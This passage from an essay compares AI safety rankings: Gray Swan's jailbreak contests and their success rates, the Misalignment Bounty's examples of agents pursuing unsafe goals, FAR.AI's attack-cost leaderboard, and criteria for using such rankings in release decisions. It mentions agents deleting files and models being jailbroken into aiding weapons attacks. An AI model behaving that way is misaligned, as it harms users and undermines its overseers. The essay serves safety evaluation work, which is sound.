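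Zou reports attack success rates of 100%, but Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* shows much lower figures. In the autumn of 2025 the most resistant model listed was a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which participants broke 1,636 times in 112,513 chats, a rate of 1.45%. The two results are compatible because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.45% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

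1 − (1 − 0.0145)^100 = 0.77

After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 99%. The top-ranked model was more resistant than the others, but a patient attacker would still have got through.

Red-teaming contests provide the strongest case that a public competition can serve safety. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can repeat the attack, fix the weakness and test the model again. The organisers want unusual ideas, whereas on Arena's text board voters with unusual tastes can distort the ranking, and a single vote doesn't show whether an answer was good. Publicity helps red-teaming because it attracts more people to look for faults.

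Fixed tests can miss these faults. Zou argues that these tests create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the model's defences. A contestant whose attack fails can change a sentence and try again, as a real criminal would.

The contests also have weaknesses. Participants attack scenarios the organisers choose, so a model may have flaws that nobody was asked to look for. Gray Swan also sells security services, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise how vulnerable AI is. Its leaderboard listed two models only as "Spica" and "Arcturus". Their developers may have learned a lot from the results, but a buyer who saw that Spica ranked ninth couldn't tell which product it was.

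*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that offered rewards for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The organisers received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Such a contest needs experts to read every submission and pick out the useful ones, but nine convincing cases could be more useful to a developer than thousands of votes.

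FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a leaderboard that uses professional testers instead of a crowd. In July 2026 the organisation compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Cost is an absolute measure, so a developer could promise not to release a model until breaking its safeguards costs at least a set amount. FAR.AI also argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker who can choose between models will choose the easiest to break, so the bottom of a safety ranking may matter more to the public than the top.

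### What makes a ranking fit for a safety decision

No one can judge whether a ranking's evidence is good enough without knowing which decision it is meant to inform. Knowing that agents sometimes delete files is enough to justify requiring approval for deletions, but far from enough to justify removing that requirement. The decision also determines what to measure. An employer needs failure rates for the kind of work it does, while a developer worried about weapons needs to know what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

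The result also has to show an absolute level, such as the number of failures per 1,000 sessions or the cost of an attack. Someone then has to decide what level is acceptable, preferably before seeing the scores. Rare and severe failures need a separate count, because a hundred fewer wrong citations don't make up for one break-in to another company's systems.

Publishers of safety rankings should disclose every model tested, the number of attempts, the judges' error rates and who paid. They can't always publish everything, because a working attack on a model with 10 million users should go to the developer first, and a secret test stops being useful once its questions are public. An independent reviewer should still be able to see anything withheld.

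Finally, someone must be required to act on the result. If contestants find a way to steal passwords and no one is responsible for fixing it, the finding doesn't make the model any safer. The person required to act might be a security chief who has to repair the flaw before launch, or a purchasing manager whose contract requires a minimum grade.

| Ranking | Decision it could inform | Absolute level | Severe failures | Disclosure | Who could act |
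|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Alignment Index | Which agent actions need approval | Failure rates, once someone sets a limit | Too rare to measure reliably | Methods public, but sessions contain users' private work | Companies using agents |
| AI Safety Index | Which company practices need to improve | Letter grades | Separate grade for existential safety | Grades and much of the evidence | Company leaders and legislators |
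| AILuminate | Whether a chatbot meets a contract's minimum grade | Only for the top grade | Results by hazard | Half the prompts secret | Buyers |
| Gray Swan's contests | Which weaknesses to fix | A working attack | Individual attacks on record | Some models unnamed | Developers' security teams |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Whether safeguards are strong enough for release | Cost of an attack | Limited to chemical, biological and cyber attacks | Models tested under the same conditions | Developers and regulators |

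Gray Swan's contests come closest to meeting these conditions when the decision is whether to repair a flaw, because the evidence is specific and goes to people who can fix it. They are much weaker evidence for releasing a model, because participants may find no successful attack simply because too few of them were skilled or they had too little time.

FAR.AI's measure suits a release decision better, if the developer commits to a minimum attack cost in advance and someone has the authority to delay the launch. The minimum would need regular review, since better AI tools could make the same attack cheaper a few months later.
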